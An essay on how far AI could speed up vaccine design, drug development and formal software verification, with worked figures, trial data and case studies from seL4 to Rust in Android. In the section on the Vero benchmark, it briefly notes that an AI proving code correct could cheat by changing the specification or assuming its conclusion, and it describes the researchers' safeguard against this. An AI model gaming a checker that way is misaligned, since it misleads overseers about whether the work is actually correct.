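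That work made a large difference. *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19* lists an efficacy of 48.2 per cent for a competing mRNA vaccine from the German company CureVac, which used fat particles too but left the RNA unmodified. CureVac also used a lower dose and tested its vaccine against newer variants, so the modification may explain only part of the gap in efficacy.

If all twenty years count as design, f rises from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent, and instant design would make the whole process more than twenty times faster. But scientists spent much of that time on experiments with cells, animals and human volunteers. If experiments that AI couldn't shorten took up half of the twenty years, the maximum speed-up drops to about 1.9 times.

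Nobody has measured how much of the delay better design could remove. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he thinks a shortage of good ideas often matters more than slow experiments. His example is CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists found it in the 1980s without knowing what it did, and it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used to edit genes. If the uses of many discoveries go unnoticed for this long, AI could save decades. This is a strong argument for giving AI time to develop general techniques before anyone needs them.

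### When a better design shortens the later stages

A good design can also make testing and distribution easier. If it makes all the later stages r times faster, the formula becomes:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f)/r + f/s)

With f at 30 per cent, a design that halves the time spent on later stages gives a speed-up of about 1.5, even if the design itself takes just as long to produce. Producing the same design instantly gives about 1.4, and combining the two gives about 2.9. It can therefore be worth spending longer on a design if the result is easier to test and deliver.

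The more effective a vaccine is, the fewer cases of disease researchers need in a trial to show that it works. With two equal groups and the usual statistical standard, they need roughly 330 cases for a 90 per cent chance of showing that a vaccine with 30 per cent efficacy works at all, about 90 cases at 50 per cent efficacy, and about 9 at 94 per cent. A trial of a highly effective vaccine could therefore be much smaller or finish much sooner.

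But regulators also want to know whether a vaccine is safe and whether it protects older people. If 15,000 people receive a vaccine and none of them has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that it affects fewer than about one person in 5,000. High efficacy doesn't reduce the number of people researchers need to establish that limit.

A vaccine is easier to distribute when it needs fewer doses or less refrigeration. Pfizer's first COVID-19 vaccine needed storage at about −70°C, while Moderna's needed about −20°C, which many more clinics could manage. Amodei makes a similar point about malaria. People can catch it repeatedly and need treatment each time, so a vaccine they take only once would simplify the logistics. Releasing mosquitoes that can't carry the disease might remove the need to reach each person.

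The malaria vaccine RTS,S took far longer than the COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists at the company now called GSK created it in 1987, and its large trial ran from 2009 to 2014 with about 15,000 infants and young children in seven African countries. Among those who started at 5 to 17 months old and later had a booster, it prevented about 36 per cent of malaria cases over four years. European regulators gave a favourable opinion in 2015, but the World Health Organization wanted pilot programmes first. The trial had raised safety concerns, partly because vaccinated children had more cases of meningitis, and nobody knew how well ordinary clinics could deliver four doses on schedule. The pilots began in 2019, and the organisation recommended wider use in October 2021.

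A single-dose vaccine with 94 per cent efficacy would have saved several of those years. But the malaria parasite is much more complex than a coronavirus, and most people who need the vaccine are poor, so companies had little commercial reason to hurry. Better design could have helped with the parasite's complexity, but not with the weak commercial incentive.

### Approval can become harder

The later stages can also get slower after a technology has been shown to work. In May 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services cancelled funding for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against bird flu. In August it announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Later that month the FDA limited its approval of the new season's COVID-19 vaccines to people aged 65 and over and younger people at higher risk. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's application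 for an mRNA flu vaccine, objecting to the older vaccine the company had used for comparison. It reversed that decision about a week later.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, justified the August cuts by saying that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. This is partly a complaint about design, since the COVID-19 vaccines prevent severe illness better than they prevent infection, and a vaccine that reliably stopped infection would address that part. But officials were also reconsidering how much evidence to demand and which risks to accept, and companies can't easily design for standards that may change during a trial. Slower approval could cancel out any time that AI saves in design.

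### How far could AI compress biology?

Amodei's estimate is one of the best-known optimistic ones. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He reasons that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and he thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

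If the later stages take as long as before, better design can make the whole process ten times faster only when design takes up at least 90 per cent of the time. Amodei expects the later stages to get shorter. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes huge studies to detect their benefits. He also blames bureaucracy, and says the COVID-19 vaccines, which took nine months to approve, arguably should have taken about two. That would have required different rules, because two doses 28 days apart and two months of follow-up take about three months, even if every volunteer joins on the same day.

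Amodei also expects AI to run many projects at once. If every drug takes a year to develop, a thousand parallel projects can produce a thousand drugs in that year. A whole field can therefore progress ten times faster while each product takes almost as long as before. This would greatly benefit medicine, but it would not help much with a plan to end the acute risk period if the plan depends on one particular product arriving in time.

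He does not expect a century of progress in a single year, and names several limits that intelligence runs into:

- Cells, animals and hardware work at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
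- Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do, including the legal requirements for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can change.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, objects that Amodei assumes AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans, when it could become much smarter. Amodei answers that extra intelligence has diminishing returns. The speed-up formula supports this for design. To remove much more of the delay, a much smarter AI would also have to shorten the later stages, perhaps by predicting how a drug affects people well enough that regulators accept smaller trials.

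He is less confident about distribution than about invention. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He worries that some people will refuse the new treatments, but expects most to accept them eventually, as they have accepted earlier medical technologies. In his view, the technologies that get held back tend to be those that need a collective political decision, such as nuclear power.

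Amodei's tenfold estimate is for an AI that can give people directions and order materials. He also suggests that it might help the public understand science well enough to reduce refusal. A science-only AI, without models of humans, would have to leave much of this to its operators, so the estimate is probably too high for it.

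## Why do drugs found by AI still take years?

Moderna could design its vaccine in two days partly because scientists already knew which protein to aim at. Most drug projects start without that knowledge, so researchers first have to choose a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. Then they look for a molecule that acts on it, is safe to take and lasts long enough in the body to work. The molecule they settle on is called the candidate.

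After tests on animals, the candidate goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 looks for safe doses, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 gives the first real evidence of whether the drug helps patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then reviews the results.

| Step | Typical length in years | Share of candidates that pass |
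|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate for a chosen target | 4.5 | – |
| Tests on animals | 1.0 | – |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 58% |
| Approval review | 1.3 | 91% |

The first two lengths come from *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010), by researchers at the drug company Eli Lilly. The other figures come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the US trade association BIO and two research firms. The whole process takes about 16 years, and about 8 per cent of the candidates that enter phase 1 reach the market. So far, AI has mainly shortened the search for a candidate.

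### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. One of its AI programs picked the protein TNIK as the target, and another generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from the search for a target to a candidate drug. That is about a third of the usual time, which doesn't even include choosing the target. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about the 18-month figure because it comes from the company itself.

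Results from the phase 2a trial, a small early form of phase 2, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, 71 patients took part for 12 weeks. Seventeen received a placebo, and three groups of 18 took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group (95 per cent interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6).

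The difference between the groups is about 119 mL. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the true difference between about −10 and +250 mL, so the result could still be due to chance. Serious side effects were also most common in the 60 mg group, where seven of 18 patients had at least one, compared with three of 17 on placebo. Liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

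A longer trial is needed because the disease progresses slowly. *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes a trial of another drug, in which American patients on placebo lost 258 mL of lung capacity in a year. At that rate they would lose about 60 mL in 12 weeks, which is less than the uncertainty in either rentosertib group.

Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will therefore last 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) gives a target of 320 patients, compared with 1,177 in the nerandomilast trial. Rentosertib's patients will all come from China, although the phase 2a researchers had called for a larger trial with patients from around the world.

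The first patient took a dose in September 2026. In the announcement by Insilico Medicine (2026), lead investigator Zuojun Xu expects approval three to four years after phase 3 starts "under favorable conditions", which would mean between mid-2029 and mid-2030. Insilico announced its candidate in February 2021, so the steps after design would take about 8.5 to 9.5 years. Even if the company had found the molecule in a day, patients would still have to wait until at least 2028.

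### A promising result that disappeared

Recursion, a US company, uses machine learning to compare images of diseased and healthy cells and searches for drugs that make the diseased cells look healthy. One of its earliest finds was REC-994, for cerebral cavernous malformation, a condition in which clusters of fragile blood vessels in the brain can bleed. Recursion's founders and their colleagues published promising results in cells and mice in 2015.

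Recursion then tested REC-994 in 62 patients for a year. In September 2024 it reported that the drug was safe and that brain scans showed signs of shrinking lesions in patients on the higher dose. But longer follow-up did not confirm the trend, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. It took ten years to learn that the effect in mice probably didn't carry over to people. Rentosertib's phase 2a trial was about the same size and much shorter, so its encouraging result could disappear in the same way.

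*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to count successes across the field. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, or 88 per cent. In phase 2, four out of ten succeeded. With so few molecules, the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, so it may be no better than the historical rate of 29 per cent. The phase 1 result is more convincing and suggests that AI helps chemists make molecules that the body tolerates, although companies may also have chosen easier targets.

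A newer analysis, presented at a 2026 cancer conference, counted 117 "AI-enabled" drugs that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed phase 1, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) by IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug makers. This count can't be used to update the success rates, because a drug can complete a phase without succeeding in it, and "AI-enabled" may include drugs in which AI played only a small part.

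### Has any AI-discovered drug reached the market?

By October 2026, no drug with both an AI-chosen target and an AI-designed molecule had been approved. Rentosertib has come closest. Some drugs that meet a looser definition are further along, and the most advanced of these still under review is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis.

Takeda, the Japanese company that owns zasocitinib, tested it in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 participants. After 16 weeks, about 70 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with about 12 per cent on placebo and 31 per cent on apremilast, an older pill. In another phase 3 trial, more than 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu, an approved rival. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for priority review and expects to decide in the first quarter of 2027.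 European regulators are also reviewing the drug.

"Computer-designed" would be a fairer description of zasocitinib than "AI-designed", the label used in BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. As IntuitionLabs explains, the drug goes back to work that the companies Nimbus and Schrödinger began around 2016. They used physics-based calculations of how tightly slightly different molecules would bind to the target, a protein called TYK2. Scientists already had good evidence that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis.

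If zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, lirafugratinib, which the FDA approved for a rare bile duct cancer on 23 September 2026, probably should too. *Discovery of lirafugratinib (RLY-4008), a highly selective irreversible small-molecule inhibitor of FGFR2* describes how its designers ran long computer simulations of two proteins that look almost identical in still images. The simulations showed that one part of the proteins moves differently, and the designers used this difference to make a molecule that blocks one protein far more than the other. In the trial behind the approval, tumours shrank substantially in 46 per cent of patients, according to Elevar Therapeutics (2026), which sells the drug. The FDA doesn't record whether AI helped to discover a drug, so any claim about the "first" AI drug depends on the definition used.

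### Faster discovery or fewer failures?

The historical success rates show what faster discovery would do for the number of new drugs. If 100 candidates enter phase 1, then on average:

100 × 0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 8 approved drugs

Changing one step at a time gives the following:

| Change | Approved drugs per 100 candidates | Years from chosen target to approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 16 |
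| Candidates found instantly | 8 | 11.5 |
| Phase 1 success raised to 88% | 13 | 16 |
| Phase 2 success doubled to 58% | 16 | 16 |
| Approval review cut to two months | 8 | 14.9 |

Finding candidates instantly would get each successful drug to patients four and a half years sooner, but it would not make any candidate more likely to work. Companies could design many more candidates, but they would still need money and patients to test them. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) puts the average cost of getting one drug through trials at more than $1 billion.

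Doubling phase 2 success produces twice as many drugs from the same 100 candidates. It matters even more when the goal is to treat one particular disease. If ten candidates enter trials and each has an independent 8 per cent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 56 per cent. At 16 per cent each, it rises to about 82 per cent.

### Why the target matters more than speed

Drugs often fail in phase 2 because blocking the target does little for the disease in people, even when it worked in cells or mice. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley (2016) use "predictive validity" to mean the correlation between how well a candidate does in a laboratory test and how well it would do in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it is useless. They found that raising this correlation by 0.1 can be worth as much as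 testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose that laboratory scores and true benefits both follow a bell curve, and a company picks the candidate with the highest score out of N. The average true benefit of that candidate is:

benefit = ρ × m(N)

Here ρ is the predictive validity and m(N) is the average highest score among N candidates. Benefit and score are both measured in standard deviations above the mean. For 1,000 candidates m(N) is about 3.24, and for 10,000 it is about 3.85. With ρ at 0.5, testing ten times as many candidates raises the expected benefit from 1.62 to 1.93. Raising ρ to 0.6 with the original 1,000 candidates gives 1.94.

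Between 1950 and 2010, chemists became much faster at making and testing molecules, but the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Scannell and Bosley suggest this happened partly because, once the best laboratory models had led to good drugs for a disease, researchers had less reason to keep using them and moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where the models are poor. An AI that only designs molecules faster might not lead to more new drugs per dollar either.

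Evidence from human genetics can help researchers choose better targets. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. TYK2 has this kind of support because people with certain variants of its gene are less likely to develop psoriasis. Zasocitinib's success therefore shows that computers can help design an excellent molecule for a good target, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can find the target.

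Rentosertib is a better test of that, but few drugs like it exist. According to one count relayed by IntuitionLabs, 67 of 6,147 drugs in clinical development were AI-discovered molecules, and only 24 involved AI-discovered targets.

### What regulators have changed

In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher programme to review selected drugs in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. By May 2026, according to the FDA (2026), it had led to seven approvals. The seventh was for Bizengri, to treat a very rare bile duct cancer. The trial had only 19 patients, and the drug had been on the market for two other cancers since 2024. In June the agency held a public meeting on how it should choose the recipients and run the reviews. Even if every drug received a voucher, the programme would cut only about a year from a 16-year process.

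In April 2025, the FDA published a plan to replace many animal tests, starting with those for antibody drugs. Companies could instead use computer models of toxicity and small clusters of human cells that imitate organs. Animal tests take about a year, so replacing them would directly save only a modest amount of time. The gain would be larger if the new methods predicted effects in people better than animal tests do, because fewer drugs would then fail in trials, but nobody yet knows how often the new methods will predict better.

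In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on using AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The agency asks a company to define the question it is using an AI model to answer, assess how much harm a wrong answer could do, and show that the model is reliable enough for that purpose. The guidance doesn't cover drug discovery. A company doesn't have to justify how it found a molecule, but it can't skip a trial just because an AI designed the molecule.

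### Waiting for people

A science-only AI could do much of the search for drug candidates, and it might raise success rates by predicting how the body responds to them. It could study livers and immune systems without a model of the human mind. It would probably have more difficulty with drugs for depression or pain, because those trials depend on how patients say they feel.

Waiting for a drug to act takes up less than half of the remaining time. Rentosertib's phase 2a patients took it for 12 weeks and its phase 3 patients will take it for 52. That is 64 weeks of the more than eight years the process will last after design. Some of the rest is hard to avoid, because patients join at different times and researchers need the results of one trial to plan the next. But another 15 months passed between the publication of the phase 2a results and the first dose in phase 3. Before a trial can start,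 a company has to raise money, agree on a plan with regulators and sign up hospitals. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the phase 3 trial needs 47 hospitals. Doctors then have to find people with a rare and serious disease who will accept that they may get a placebo for a year.

People can do this work much faster when they have a strong enough reason, as they did in 2020, when they overlapped the COVID-19 vaccine trials and paid for doses in advance. A drug that a government considered vital might get similar treatment. Its trials would still need to last long enough to show an effect, but the gaps between them could shrink to weeks.

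A drug can't always go on sale as soon as it is approved. The FDA approved Takeda's narcolepsy drug Orzeyful on 5 August 2026. When Takeda (2026) reported its results for the six months to the end of September, patients could get the drug in Japan and China but not in the United States, where the Drug Enforcement Administration still had to decide how tightly to control it. By contrast, the company's blood disorder drug Mimrylo gained approval on 28 August and reached American patients the same month.

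Insurers and health services must also agree to pay for a new drug. For lung fibrosis, doctors already have nintedanib and pirfenidone, which slow the disease somewhat but have unpleasant side effects. Drug Discovery News reports that both are about to become cheaper as their patents expire, which will make them hard to displace. Even if rentosertib works better, insurers may ask patients to try the cheaper drugs first.

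## Why is formally verified software still rare?

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) observes that industrial software engineers rarely write proofs that their programs work, even for medical devices and aircraft. Unlike a drug trial, such a proof needs no volunteers and usually no licence, and copying the finished program costs almost nothing, so slow experiments and regulators can't be causing the whole adoption gap.

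Formal verification means writing a specification of what a program should do, then producing a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program always does it.

### What a proof guarantees

A programmer can test a sorting function on a few thousand lists, but there are about 10^96 possible lists of just ten 32-bit integers. *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (2025) compares a test to an experiment. A single failure shows that the code is wrong, but passing any practical number of tests doesn't show that it is right.

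A proof covers every possible list. Suppose the function takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each in its place among those already sorted. The sorted part starts empty, and an empty list is in order. Each insertion keeps it in order, so the output is in order however long the input is. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Coq, checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

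Before anyone can prove that a sorting function is correct, someone has to write down what "sort" means. A proof assistant only checks the program against this specification, so it can't detect a missing condition. For example, if the specification only requires that no number in the output is larger than the one after it, a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list provably meets it. Adding "the output contains the same numbers as the input" rules out the empty list, but a function that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 might still pass. The specification also has to require that each number appears as many times in the output as in the input.

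### seL4

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine, so a bug in it can compromise the whole machine. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages.

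*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team built the seL4 kernel. They wrote an abstract specification of what each operation should do and a detailed one of how the kernel does it. Then they proved that the detailed version does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed version allows. The kernel therefore never crashes and always behaves as the abstract specification requires. The team later proved that the compiled program matches the C code, and that the kernel can stop one program from reading or changing another's data without permission.

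| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the detailed specification fits the abstract one | 8 |
| Proving that the C code fits the detailed specification | 3 |
| Proving the security properties | 4.1 |
| Proving that the compiled program fits the C code | 2 |

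Even without the last two rows, the proof took about nine times as much work as building the kernel. Ordinary use, in student projects and an attempt to move seL4 to another processor, had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the team began proving that code in earnest. The proof exposed another 144, mostly typos, misreadings of the specification and places where programmers had forgotten to carry a change through.

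The guarantee holds only if the hardware works and the assembly code, the start-up code and the management of the processor's caches are correct, all of which Klein and colleagues assumed. Their proof therefore can't rule out attacks that exploit hardware flaws. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors that lets one program work out another's secrets from tiny differences in timing.

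### Do verified programs hold up?

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run, and its developers have proved that most of this translation preserves the meaning of the code. In *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers*, Regehr, Yang and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers on random C programs written by their tool, Csmith. They compared what each program did after different compilers had translated it. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

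CompCert also had bugs at first, but they were in parts without a proof. In a passage from the study quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), the researchers report testing a newer version for about six CPU-years (equivalent to one processor running for six years) without finding a wrong translation. They found such errors in every other compiler they tested. CompCert may still contain some that the tests missed.

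DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested verified software against human attackers. In 2013, hackers it had hired broke into the ordinary software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. The agency's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme then rebuilt the most important software. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher reports that researchers first tried their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. The new design used seL4 to keep the helicopter's programs separate from one another.

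*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 mission near Mesa, Arizona, during which malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the helicopter's mission computer. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019), the attack compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect safe flight. DARPA was confident enough to repeat the hacking experiment with two test pilots on board. A small verified core was enough to contain attackers who had already got into other parts, although the programme did not prove the whole helicopter correct and one team of attackers can't try everything.

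### Where verification has spread

Hundreds of millions of people use verified code without knowing it. Since 2017 Mozilla's Firefox has included verified cryptographic routines from HACL*, a library by academic and industrial researchers. Google's Chrome uses arithmetic code from a similar project, Fiat-Crypto. These routines help a browser set up an encrypted connection to a website.

Cryptography suits verification unusually well. A routine may be only a few hundred lines long, its specification is a published mathematical definition that hardly ever changes, and a mistake can expose the data of everyone who uses it. A browser maker can replace an old routine with a verified one in a normal update. Users don't notice the change, so the browser maker doesn't have to persuade them to accept it.

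Amazon's cloud business has used formal methods since about 2011. Its engineers describe the design of a system in a precise language, and a program then explores every state that a small version of the design can reach. In one database, this exposed a data-loss bug that took 35 steps to trigger, which a tester would be very unlikely to find. The method checks the design and not the finished code, so it gives a weaker guarantee than seL4's proof. But Amazon pays for its own outages, runs the servers itself and can install a fix without asking its customers.

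### Which obstacles are technical?

The most obvious technical obstacle is the cost of proofs. Klein and colleagues put the cost of writing and verifying the seL4 kernel at $362 per line. They estimated that an experienced team could build and verify a similar kernel for $127 per line, only about twice the cost of ordinary software, and hoped that better tools would soon halve that figure. But few teams have the experience. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs.

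Maintaining a proof is also a technical problem, and it is harder to plan for. When seL4's developers spent a day on a small optimisation, updating the proof took another two or three days. Adding a new kind of single-use permission for replying to messages affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original effort. A company that changes its product every week would struggle to keep such a proof up to date.

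Writing the specification is only partly technical. For seL4 it took about half a person-year, because people who build kernels largely agree on what a kernel should do. Nobody has a comparable definition of a good payroll system, so somebody has to ask the accountants what they do when, for example, an employee leaves halfway through a month, and notice which exceptions the accountants forgot to mention. A science-only AI could help specify the kernel but would be poorly suited to questioning the accountants.

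Old software is also hard to verify or replace. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines, and verifying them at about $327 per line, the cost of seL4's proof alone, would cost roughly $10 billion. The real cost could be far higher, because Linux wasn't written with proofs in mind and its parts interact in many more ways than seL4's. Replacing old software with something easier to verify means persuading everyone who depends on it to switch.

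The remaining obstacle is that developers may have little financial reason to verify their software. A buyer comparing two internet routers can see their prices and speeds but not their flaws, so a maker that pays for a proof may not be able to charge more. Software licences also usually disclaim liability. Kleppmann calls bugs a negative externality, a cost that falls mostly on users rather than the developer.

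A simple calculation shows how this interacts with the cost of proof. If bugs would cause damage B, the developer bears a share s of it, and a proof that prevents it costs C, then verification pays for the developer only when:

C < s × B

Suppose a proof would prevent $5 million of damage (B), and the developer would otherwise bear 10 per cent of that damage (s). At seL4's cost, the proof for a 10,000-line program would cost about $3.3 million (C). That is less than the damage it would prevent, but the developer would lose $2.8 million by paying for it. If AI made proofs ten times cheaper, C would fall to $330,000 and the developer would gain. Cheaper proofs can therefore make up for weak liability, but not if the developer bears only 1 per cent of the damage, because even the cheaper proof would then lose the developer money. Lawmakers can also raise s directly. A revised EU directive, due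 to apply from December 2026, makes software makers liable for some kinds of harm that defective products do to consumers.

### AI learns to write proofs

If the effort that proofs require is the main obstacle, verified software should spread quickly once AI can write them. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) take roughly this view in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, blaming hand-written proofs for keeping verified software rare. Progress since 2025 makes it possible to start testing the idea.

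*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether language models could write code from a formal specification and prove that the code meets it. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a tool for the programming language Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the reasoning to automatic solvers, while Lean usually needs a more explicit proof. The tasks also differed between languages, which may explain part of the gap.

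The same study reports that success on an easier Dafny test, in which models restore missing hints to existing programs, rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that 96 per cent is the share of programs that at least one model solved. The best single model solved about 89 per cent.

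These tasks are much smaller than a kernel. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* used a theorem from seL4 to illustrate why language models struggled with real systems. Human experts prove such theorems using the many lemmas (smaller results used to prove bigger ones) and proof techniques they have built up for software verification.

By July, Kan and colleagues had much better results on some very hard proofs. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, working through an ordinary coding tool, one lemma at a time, with up to 30 attempts at each. After each attempt, the proof assistant either accepted the proof or returned the step that had failed. Claude proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs in which several processes share memory, and all 217 lemmas in a safety proof for parts of Rust's standard library.

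However, human experts had already done some of the hardest work by deciding which lemmas to prove and stating them correctly. Iris is also public, so the model may have seen many of the human proofs in training. The result is strong evidence that AI can fill in the proofs of a well-planned project, but weaker evidence that it can plan one.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested something closer to planning. It turned 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. The AI had to write the code and prove that it met every specification in a project, since a single unproved condition can hide a bug. The best system completed 27 of the 43 projects, and 10 were not completed by any system. The AI often tried to prove each specification separately when it needed to build a shared library of lemmas first. On the harder projects, it also rewrote code in ways that broke proofs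 elsewhere, the same upkeep problem that seL4 had.

An AI can't persuade a proof checker to accept a wrong argument, but it could still cheat by changing the specification or assuming what it is supposed to prove. Ye and colleagues therefore copied only the permitted parts of the AI's work into a clean project and rejected proofs that relied on new assumptions.

They also let the AI submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the supplied code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that people had missed when checking the projects by hand, but they couldn't reliably expose a specification that requires too little. The faulty sorting specification, for example, is easy to satisfy, so no such proof exists.

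### Will cheap proofs make verification mainstream?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He expects AI to make proofs vastly cheaper, and thinks programmers will also need them more, because nobody wants to review huge amounts of AI-written code by hand. Model errors matter less here, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. He expects the difficulty to shift to writing specifications, which he considers far quicker than writing proofs. He suspects that the limit on adoption will soon be whether people realise that the methods have become practical.

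The 2026 results support the first part of his prediction. However, they measure what AI can prove rather than how much verified software companies ship, and ten months is too short to judge a change in engineering culture. Earlier experience suggests that even a convincing demonstration can take a long time to lead to use. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported completing an initial integration of seL4 into its mission software for aircraft, eight years after the helicopter flight and 16 years after the original proof. This was for defence, where buyers care more than most about security and can pay for it.

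### A partial guarantee that did spread

Programmers have widely adopted one weaker guarantee, memory safety. In C and C++, a program can write past the end of a block of memory or use memory it has already released, and attackers often exploit such errors to take over a machine. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, prevents most of these bugs. Its compiler tracks which part of a program may use each piece of memory and rejects code that breaks the rules.

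In effect, the Rust compiler checks a small proof every time it runs, using the same specification for every program, so the programmer doesn't have to write the proof or the specification. But the guarantee is much narrower. Rust would accept the sorting function that always returns an empty list, because the function handles memory safely.

Google began putting Rust into Android several years ago. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. In 2025 their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell below 20 per cent for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Google did this mainly by changing the language of new code, without rewriting all its existing code. By 2025 its developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to the platform.

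Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure comes from one bug in about five million lines, which Google caught before release, and people have had much longer to find bugs in the old code. But even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, it would still be a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

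Rust also benefits the people who have to adopt it. Google's developers spent about 25 per cent less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. A team that cares only about finishing sooner therefore has a reason to switch, even if its bugs would mostly have harmed users rather than the team. Full verification has rarely given developers a similar benefit.

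### Half a million lines in 11 days

Until recently, moving old code to Rust was expensive. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, moved it from the Zig language to Rust. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and that three engineers would have needed about a year. With up to 64 copies of an unreleased Claude model working at once, the move took 11 days and cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per original line. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result, and the cost excludes his time.

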